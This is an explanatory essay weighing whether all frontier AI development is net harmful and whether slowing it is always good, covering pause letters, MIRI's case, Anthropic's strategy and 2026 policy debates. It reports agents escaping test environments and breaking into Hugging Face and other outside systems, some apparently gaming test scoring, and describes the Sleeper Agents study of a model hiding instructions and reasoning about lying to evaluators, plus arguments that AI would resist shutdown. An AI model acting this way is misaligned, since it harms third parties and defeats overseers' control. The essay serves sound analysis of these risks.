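# Is all frontier AI development net harmful, and is slowing it always good?

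## The two claims and how they differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of this work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They train each model for months on very large numbers of specialised chips. Many researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, think future models could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, or the models might act against the people who run them in ways that nobody could stop. Catastrophic risk is the probability of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction.

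Two claims about frontier AI development often go together. One is that every frontier project makes catastrophe more likely, whoever runs it. The other is that slowing the frontier is always good. A person can consistently hold either claim without the other, although they sound alike.

### Kinds of slowing

Slowing covers any measure that makes frontier capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. The main kinds differ in whom they bind.

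A single company can pause on its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its work after a run of security incidents, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In November, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own. By the company's account it moved the start of its next big training run back by at least six weeks. The blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates two things a lone company might be doing when it slows. It may be "burning a lead", spending months of advantage on safety while staying in front, or it may be dropping out of the race and accepting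 that others will pass it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes for himself.)

A government can instead set the pace for every developer in its territory. Under pacing, development continues, but only as fast as safety measures keep up. In the version Carlsmith describes, before taking the next risky step, a company gives a regulator a safety case (a documented argument that the step is safe) and waits for approval. The companies still compete and keep their secrets from one another. He compares this to aviation, where the regulator certifies planes but doesn't build them.

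An international ban binds countries as well as companies. One recent design came from more than two dozen researchers, two of whom explained it to Nautilus in November 2026. The United States and China would agree to a halt of about ten years on making chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Each country would join only if it could verify that the other was complying.

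### The claims stated exactly

Both claims are about counterfactual effects, meaning the difference between the world with a project or policy and the world without it. A company may have a spotless record and still make the world more dangerous, if its success draws in careless competitors. It may also build something dangerous and leave the world safer than it would have been, if somebody worse would have built the same thing a month later.

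The harm claim is that for every frontier developer *d*,

P(catastrophe with *d*) − P(catastrophe without *d*) > 0.

The slowing claim is that every measure that slows frontier AI development makes the world better in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

The word "without" in the harm claim leaves open what everyone else does in the developer's absence. Carlsmith gives an example in which two rival countries could each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Your own rush therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival would rush anyway, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have held back. Carlsmith offers these figures as illustrations, not estimates,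 but they show why two people can agree on every danger of the technology and still disagree about whether a given company does harm, since they may have different assumptions about what its rivals would do.

### Why the harm claim does not give the slowing claim

If the harm claim is true, every project adds risk, so stopping any project seems to remove some. A common objection is that a measure that stops only the most careful developer leaves less careful ones to continue. That objection is insufficient as it stands, because if the careful developer adds risk too, the world is still safer without it.

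The reply still works because stopping a company is different from its never having existed. Its competitors already have its published methods, and they have already raised money and hired people to keep up with it. When it closes, its engineers, customers and chips go to them. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would have been 18% had nobody founded the careful company. The company then adds 2 points, as the harm claim requires. A law that shuts it tomorrow might still raise the risk to 22%, because the race it helped to start would continue without its safety work.

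The inference fails when a measure affects more than one developer, even if "without" keeps the same meaning throughout. An example, again with invented numbers, has two careful developers, A and B, and a reckless one, R.

| Developers at work | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A, B and R | 20% |
| B and R | 18% |
| A and R | 18% |
| A and B | 10% |
| R alone | 24% |

Removing any one developer lowers the risk, so the harm claim holds for all three. But stopping both A and B raises it to 24%. This could happen if R copies safety methods from whichever careful rival remains, and has no one to copy when both are gone. Whether real developers behave this way is an empirical question, but as long as the table is possible, it shows that the effect of removing developers one at a time does not determine the effect of removing several.

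The slowing claim does not imply the harm claim either. A developer might do valuable safety research without speeding up the frontier. Stopping its work would not slow anyone else, so the slowing claim would not apply to it, and its work could still not be net harmful.

### Risk alone, or everything

The two claims also cover different effects. The harm claim is only about catastrophic risk, while the slowing claim is about whether slowing makes the world better, which also depends on delayed cures, forgone growth, and shifts in power. "Net harmful" can have either the narrow or the broad sense, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

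A rough calculation with Carlsmith's figures shows that the same delay can be a gain or a loss depending on what is counted. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction from AI by half a percentage point. That is still a gain after subtracting the chance of another catastrophe during the year, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which he puts at about 0.1% for the sake of argument. But roughly 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence would have ended those deaths, which is a very large supposition, the delay means 60 million more deaths, while the lower extinction risk saves, in expectation, 0.5% of 8 billion people, or 40 million. The delay is then a net loss for people now alive. It becomes a gain again, probably an enormous one, if we also count the generations whom extinction would prevent from ever living.

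Judgments of a project can differ in the same way. A company could slightly raise the risk of catastrophe but do so much for medicine that someone who counts all the effects would call its work good on balance, while someone who counts only catastrophic risk would call it harmful. Much of the public disagreement is between people who haven't noticed that they are counting different effects.

### What "all" and "always" commit a person to

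The harm claim covers all frontier AI developers, and the slowing claim covers all measures that slow development, including clumsy and badly timed ones. A single developer that lowers the total risk would refute the harm claim, and a single slowdown that makes things worse would refute the slowing claim.

Carlsmith advocates slowing AI development but rejects the claim that slowing it is always good. He wants governments to be able to restrain development and thinks several years of well-run delay would probably be worth it, but he lists ways restraint could do net harm. It could concentrate power over AI in one project or country, give authoritarian states an advantage, or provoke a political backlash without improving safety. It could also build up an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as accumulated computing power, that lets capabilities jump when a pause ends.

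No one can observe a counterexample of this kind directly, though, because that would require seeing a world without Anthropic or a world in which a pause took place. Each proposed exception therefore rests on an estimate, which a defender of "all" or "always" can dispute.

The weaker forms of the two claims are harder to refute. "Most frontier projects raise catastrophic risk" can be true even if one project does not, and "slowing usually helps" can be true even if one law is botched. But less follows from the weaker forms. If most projects are harmful, we still need to know which ones are the exceptions, and every company that says it puts safety first will claim to be one. If slowing usually helps, opponents of a particular measure bear the burden of explaining what is wrong with it, which they can sometimes do. Refuting the strong forms would not establish their opposites either, so one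 bad pause would not show that racing is safe.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them.

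The letter collected 31,810 signatures. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed it, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff admitted that some early names were false because people had maliciously added them before the institute tightened its checks. The staff also said that the letter's demand didn't cover existing products or most AI research, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The letter asked for one particular slowdown by everyone at the frontier, so it doesn't commit its signatories to either of the strong claims.

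No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had "lost that battle" but might be winning a longer one over public opinion. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told Semafor in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown at all. That claim is convenient in hindsight, but it fits later events better than the letter's stated demand does. A year after the letter, another co-founder, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. He pointed to new government activity, including an American executive order, a 28-country declaration at a British summit and the European Union's AI Act, but did not show that the letter caused any of it. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence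 until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

By then the companies were moving faster still, but in the summer of 2026 some of their leaders began calling for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace." *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who owns xAI, backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and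 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not.

None of these executives was endorsing the 2023 letter. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that worry him. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the American calls as fearmongering.

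### Four positions

People in this dispute hold, in the main, one or more of these views:

- **Stop.** Every frontier project raises catastrophic risk, whoever runs it, and any slowing is a gain. This accepts both claims in full. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, speaks for the demand to stop. He compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks that merely driving slower will not save the passengers.
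- **Build carefully.** A careful developer, meaning a company that builds frontier models and says it puts safety first, lowers the total risk by being there. This denies the harm claim. It is Anthropic's account of itself: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a company run on its principles could make the overall risk smaller than if the company did not exist.
- **Do not delay.** Slowing has costs of its own, in lives and in exposure to other dangers, and past some point they exceed what it buys. This denies the slowing claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Carlsmith reports his 2026 paper, argues that for people now alive only fairly short delays pay off.
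- **Slow under conditions.** Slowing helps if the right developers slow down, at the right time, and use the time well. This also denies the slowing claim, but keeps something like "usually" or "when done properly". Carlsmith holds a version of it.

The views can overlap. Amodei defends building carefully and also wants a slower pace, but he calls a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". Someone else could believe that all frontier development is net harmful, wish that no frontier company had ever opened, and still oppose a law that would close only the best of them.

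## The case that every frontier project raises the risk of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the dangers of such AI for over two decades. They also helped write MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted it on the forum LessWrong a month before the book came out, and describe it as independent of the book.

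Applied to frontier developers, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody has a method for making superhuman AI safe.
2. Each advance at the frontier brings superhuman AI nearer.
3. Safety work on today's models does not carry over to superhuman ones.
4. So a careful developer shortens the time left without removing the danger.

### Why MIRI thinks nobody can make it safe

Engineers create a modern AI model by running a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the outputs score well, rather than by designing each part. Afterwards, they can't tell from those values why the model does what it does.

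MIRI divides the problem of aiming a superintelligence into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be good if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers both unsolved and the inner problem more basic, because training acts on a model's behaviour and gives developers no way to check what the model is aiming at. Its main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped pass on genes, yet it produced people with a taste for sugar and fat, which was useful until they invented junk food. Training could similarly produce a system whose goals match its developers' only in conditions like those it was trained in.

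On this view, an AI system with the wrong goal would be lethal even without malice. A system that reliably completes long tasks must overcome obstacles, and people who might switch it off or retrain it are obstacles to almost any goal. People also live on energy and materials that the system could use for something else. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

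Other worried people give much lower estimates. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, who has given 10% over twenty years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks the risk of an AI takeover is between 1% and 40% and that many partial measures would each help a bit.

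This gap also affects how much it matters who builds superintelligence. If the risk is 30% and good work could lower it to 20%, who builds it matters a great deal. MIRI thinks it hardly matters, and expects the same result from a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. It compares superintelligence to a bomb that kills its builder along with everyone else, and so sees no advantage in building it first.

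### Why each advance counts

MIRI expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it with little pause. Within about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. AI that can do AI research could also speed up the development of its successors.

The second of these reasons is stronger now than when MIRI wrote. In *AI #194*, published in November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz described forecasters' reactions to new findings on how much AI was accelerating AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now had a baseline scenario in which an explosive feedback loop starts in 2027. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk" of takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz took the danger seriously but thought people had revised their forecasts too far.

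Some of the argument's targets accept part of this premise. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though people dispute by how much. But the premise doesn't cover everything a frontier company does. A company that only matched what its rivals had already released, and published nothing, might not bring superhuman AI any closer.

### Why today's safety work might not help

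A careful developer can answer that it is searching for the missing method, and that its present models are the place to search. MIRI doubts this, partly because good behaviour from a model that has no chance of taking over may be poor evidence about a superintelligence that could. Similarly, you would learn little about whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching.

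If developers penalise every sign of a dangerous plan during training, the model may stop making such plans or may only stop showing them, and developers may not be able to tell which. Engineers normally learn by letting things fail and fixing them, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to fix it.

MIRI cites as evidence "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret under evaluation, and even reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that the evaluators would release it. The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss a hidden aim, but much weaker evidence that hidden aims arise by themselves, since the researchers had planted this one.

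The companies also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, argues that this won't work, because a system that isn't superhuman can't solve the problem, and a superhuman system that isn't yet safe will kill you instead of doing the research.

The dilemma overlooks a middle range, in which a system might speed up alignment research a great deal but still be too weak to overpower anyone. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) describes a fallback plan based on that possibility. Safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as they can, then stop for as long as their lead lasts and use AI on the brink of superintelligence to study alignment. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and recommends it only if nobody can get a global pause in time. MIRI rejects it because the research would depend on systems that nobody has yet aligned.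 No experiment has settled whether there is a usable middle range, or how long AI would stay in it.

### Samin's case against working on capabilities at Anthropic

Samin applies the argument to Anthropic. He thinks dozens of its employees do capabilities work (work that makes models more capable) because they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they wouldn't take the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He tells them they are mistaken, and that by taking part in the race Anthropic makes everyone's death more likely and brings it nearer.

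He doesn't extend this criticism to everyone who works at Anthropic. He has no strong view about people who do alignment work there, and he calls some of Anthropic's safety research very useful, mostly because he thinks it confirms how hard alignment is. So he is arguing that the harm from Anthropic's capabilities work outweighs the good of its presence at the frontier.

If extinction were certain whatever anyone did, a company could bring it nearer but couldn't make it more likely. If the risk without Anthropic were 98%, Anthropic could add at most two percentage points. The claim that a project raises the risk therefore depends on there being some chance of avoiding extinction that the project could reduce. For MIRI, that chance lies in an international halt, and a developer that speeds up AI by a month leaves governments one month less in which they might agree to one.

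Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection to the careful developers' reasoning. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he compares Alexander's fallback plan with a tech entrepreneur's openly domineering call for America to win the race. He thinks the two differ in tone, but that both amount to good people hurrying to build a dangerous thing before bad people do. His summary gives too little weight to the stop in Alexander's plan, which lasts as long as the lead does. But his complaint does apply to the period before the stop, because a company that wants a longer lead has to develop AI faster first. Amodei denies that this is what Anthropic means by a "race to the top", its name for competition in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them.

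### Whether anyone defends "always"

MIRI wants a long halt to work on superintelligence, but it doesn't claim that every slowdown helps. It points out that cautious projects may stop voluntarily while incautious ones continue, and that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. It calls for an effective worldwide ban, lasting at least until scientists agree that someone can build superintelligence without destroying humanity.

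The closest thing to an unqualified "always" comes from Alexander, who opposes the view. He coined "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the position that companies, countries and individual employees must stop even if they expect everyone else to keep racing. He thinks people who hold it would ruin the chances of his fallback plan for little or no gain.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks that description should fit hardly anyone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited or conditional pause, in which a company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its example doesn't lead others to pause. This is much weaker than claiming that slowing is always good, since Irving says in advance when the slowing should end.

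Mowshowitz comes closer in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and he calls their work "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not only because of its results. Yet he allows that someone with a very good reason might continue. More importantly, a duty to stop isn't a claim about effects. A person can think it wrong to join a robbery while admitting that the gang will manage without them, and someone can quit a frontier company on the same ground without believing that quitting lowers the risk.

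The AI Futures Project also wants a pause now and attaches a condition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the best course is to pause research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. If the deal fails and China is determined to race, his group would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Häggström, who wants the car in the fog stopped, decided after reading Amodei's second essay that his comparison had been too kind. He concluded that Anthropic was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85 rather than to 50.

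Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, is more cautious than any of them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that the first guess about slowing "should be a strong 'probably'", but that she had no strong view on whether anyone should try it. She objected that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the idea almost without thinking. In her view, they would take on the very ambitious task of designing a safe godlike machine, yet call it unrealistic to persuade people not to build an unsafe one.

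Most of her evidence is meant to show that restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. Geneticists in the 1970s halted some of their own experiments and then wrote rules for them. Almost nobody clones humans, although no treaty among all the countries concerned forbids it. Sometimes people leave a valuable technology undeveloped for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

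These cases show that profit and curiosity don't force every technology into existence, but not that the restraint did any good. By Grace's own figure, strep A was killing 500,000 people a year while the ban on trials lasted. She also argues that nobody has a selfish reason to build a machine that would probably destroy its maker. This applies only to makers who believe in the danger, and many of those now racing either don't believe in it or think they can manage it.

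### The argument that safety measures make things worse

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use a similar pessimism to argue against safety work in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she'll climb higher and the fall will kill her. Without it, she'll break a few bones, so you should refuse to give it to her.

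For AI the argument has four assumptions:

- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The paper counts an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure.
- We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

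It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which steps that seem reasonable lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because a sterile scalpel doesn't later become more dangerous.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers consider three replies. First, every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or equipment. Second, near-perfect safety requires very fine control, while damage requires none. Third, even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will still fluctuate, and one bad fluctuation late on would be enough for catastrophe.

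Suppose the optimist's safety measure cuts the chance of a first failure from certainty to *p* but raises the deaths in that failure from *D*₁ to *D*₂. It lowers expected deaths only if *p* × *D*₂ < *D*₁. If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million, *p* must be below 1%. If the later failure would kill only 15,000, *p* need only be below two-thirds. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how steeply damage rises with capability, and the paper assumes a steep rise without measuring it.

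The second reply is that if the climber must fall, mitigation can put a net under her. The philosophers doubt that anyone could build nets good enough for very powerful AI, and they add that nets can change when the fall happens. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure occurs, so a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If mitigation instead makes failure equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average year is still 5, but the expected damage rises to 41. The philosophers allow that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having, since a climber could grab them on the way down.

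The third reply, which they call holism, is that we should look beyond the first disaster, because people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. The most awkward case for the philosophers is their own example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Obviously you should save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the larger one on the town. They answer that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will come regardless, and that a reputation for safety might attract money and bring the worst one forward. But they admit that the calculation is complicated. This is a large concession, because their argument ranks choices by how bad the first disaster is, when what we care about is the total.

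The argument is also awkward for people who want to slow AI. If it is sound, a careful developer is worse than a careless one, because its models become more powerful before they fail. Pacing would be harmful for the same reason, since development continues once safety has caught up. Only a lasting stop avoids the objection, and the philosophers mention bans on some AI research as one policy that might follow.

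### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, agents built by several companies reached outside systems without permission, though nothing that happened that year was a failure by the philosophers' definition. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

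Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, writes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost very little. But he takes it as a warning, because he thinks a more capable swarm with the same aims could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He made this forecast while arguing for a policy, and the incident can't confirm it.

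Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar drew a stronger conclusion from the incidents. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they responded with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

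In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto gives two possible explanations for the break-ins, that the technology is uncontrollable or that the whole industry was negligent. He thinks the choice between them is irrelevant to his political point, but it matters a good deal to whether every frontier project is harmful. If the problem was negligence, a careful developer can fix its test environments and show others how, but those fixes will only delay the harm if companies can't control their agents.

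The incidents fit both readings, because each required an agent that went beyond its task and a barrier that failed to contain it. They happened at more than one company, which makes it harder to blame a single careless firm, but the whole industry could have been careless. We would learn more by seeing whether agents still tried to get out after the companies repaired the barriers.

The incidents did little damage, but MIRI had warned in 2025 that the first models to cross a dangerous threshold would be bad at the dangerous thing, and that some observers would wrongly conclude that the behaviour was harmless. That caution is reasonable, but if large harm would support the theory and small harm doesn't count against it, these incidents can't do much to test it. They do show that frontier companies could not reliably keep their 2026 models within bounds, which makes it harder to trust a promise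 that they will manage with stronger ones.

### Amodei's reply about the dice

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI development depends on what developers do. He writes that pessimists wrongly treat that chance as fixed, as if development were a throw of "grim cosmic dice". How carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and how willing it is to hold the model back all affect whether people lose control of it. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

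This is a fair reply to someone who thinks care makes no difference, but it is less effective against MIRI, which agrees that the outcome depends on how people build superintelligence. MIRI objects that no developer, however diligent, currently knows how to build it safely. Without that knowledge, care helps little, just as a surgeon's care helps little in an operation that nobody has worked out how to perform.

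In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland doubts it too, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He also thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

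No developer has shown that it can build superhuman AI safely. Amodei could fairly answer that nobody can show this before building it, and that his critics haven't proved it impossible. But he is the one proposing to go ahead, so the lack of proof is a strong reason for caution and for not taking a company's word. It doesn't show that every frontier project raises the risk of catastrophe, though, since a project could still reduce the risk by more than it adds.

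### Which premise carries the word "all"

Let *q* be the chance that someone builds superintelligence before the world has either made it safe or banned it, and let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if they do. The risk is *q* × *r*. A careful developer raises *q* by speeding up AI development and may lower *r* through its safety work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 80% without the developer and 84% with it, and that *r* would be 95% without its safety work. The risk without the developer is then 76%. To keep the risk at that level, the developer's safety work must lower *r* to about 90.5%, a cut of roughly a twentieth of its starting value. If *r* starts at 20%, the work must lower it to about 19%, which is also a cut of about a twentieth. So a person can be far less pessimistic than MIRI and still think a careful developer does harm, as long as they think its safety work cuts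 *r* by less than that.

The case depends on the claim that today's safety work won't carry over to superhuman AI, and that claim has to hold for every project. The other two premises aren't enough without it. No developer has a method for making superhuman AI safe today, but one of them might find a method, or part of one. Every project does some harm by bringing superhuman AI nearer, but some project's benefits could outweigh that harm. The claim about safety work is also the premise with the least direct evidence, since nobody has a superhuman system to test it on. Amodei rejects it outright, calling present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

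The claim that all frontier AI development is net harmful can be true even if there is some carry-over, as long as it is too small in every case to make up for the lost time. This must hold even for the developer that does the most safety work and speeds up the others least.

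## The case for careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and, as NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports, worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. In 2021 they started a rival. They reasoned that powerful AI was coming whatever any one company did, so the total risk would be lower if some of the people building it put safety first.

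In March 2023 the company said a major reason it existed was that safety researchers had to study frontier models, which required an institution able to work with large models and willing to prioritise safety. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should think and behave, it calls its position "a calculated bet", because it considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway. Amodei makes a larger claim in his November 2026 essay, that one careful company can make the whole industry's models safer by publishing methods that others adopt, setting standards they want to match, and telling the public about the risks.

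If the larger claim is true, a careful developer has much less to achieve on its own. In the earlier example, it had to cut the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe by about a twentieth to offset speeding up the field. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and their models start out equally dangerous. If the careful developer improves only its own models, it has to make them 20% less dangerous. If the other three copy it and each get half the benefit, an 8% reduction is enough.

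The premise that powerful AI is coming anyway is questionable, because the companies building it help decide whether it comes. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on others continuing to build it. Mowshowitz would therefore like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, the case for Anthropic depends heavily on his belief that AI is worth building now, and is much weaker for anyone who doubts that.

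### Research on frontier models

Anthropic's original reason for building large models was to study them. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early account by someone who was considering a job there, lists what would have to be true for this to do more good than harm. Advanced AI has to develop from present methods, and researchers must be able to learn something about later models by studying how today's behave. There must be no better plan that avoids keeping up with the frontier. If the company brings advanced AI forward by some months or years, it must bring forward the means of aligning it by more. It also has to keep its priorities despite its investors, and change its plan if the plan stops making sense.

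Anthropic's plan is partly hedged against the possibility that advanced AI will need quite different methods from today's. In that case, its research would be less useful, but its part in the race would also do less harm, because faster progress with today's methods wouldn't lead to dangerous advanced AI.

A commenter on the post asked which behaviours appear only in large models and matter enough to justify the risk. The job-seeker suggested Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model judge answers against written principles, but hoped somebody better informed would confirm that it fails in small models. How much safety research needs the newest models is a disputed question of fact. Even if most of it does, a safety-minded group might not have to build those models itself. METR builds none, and its staff were able to study Anthropic's from inside the company, but only because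 Anthropic let them in.

The cost of this research also helps explain why Anthropic became a competitor. By the same early account, frontier models cost more than donors were likely to pay, so the company needed investors and revenue. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that in the summer of 2022 Amodei still decided not to release the first Claude, because he feared it would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and a race began anyway. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling what was, by some measures, the most capable model available to the public. The research argument doesn't explain why a company should be ahead, only why it would want to be near the front.

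### Methods that other companies adopt

A safety method lowers the risk from rivals' models only if Anthropic publishes it, it works, and the rivals adopt it before they would have found something as good themselves. Amodei writes that other companies "could" adopt published methods. This is plausible, since copying a method takes much less work than inventing one. But outsiders can't easily check how often it happens, because they would have to know where a company's training methods came from and what it would have used instead.

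Some safety methods also make AI more profitable. Another commenter on the early account pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models on people's ratings of answers. Some researchers count this as alignment work because it teaches a model to do what people want. It also makes a better product, and the commenter thought it was removing obstacles to commercial use and feeding a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter also expected interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, to improve capabilities before it improved safety. Rivals have the most reason to copy safety methods that also help them sell, so wide adoption doesn't by itself show that the risk has fallen.

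### Practices that rivals copy

Amodei describes how he spreads good practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

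This lowers the risk only if applicants care about practices that matter and rivals copy the substance of those practices as well as the name. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want.

Scaling policies are the best-documented example of a practice that spread. Under a scaling policy, a developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises not to go beyond a given capability level until the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar policies by the time TIME profiled Anthropic in 2024. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments wanted such policies too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024,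 sixteen companies promised to publish them. California and New York have since passed laws requiring published safety frameworks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

Companies left the early policies vague on purpose. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it finds problems. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.) He suggested that critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle the questions left open.

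Developers can also remove the most demanding part of a safety policy when they revise it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Critics of the company stress this change in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, when it wrote in its policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Competition can evidently spread exceptions as well as commitments, although nobody has shown that Anthropic copied its exception from OpenAI.

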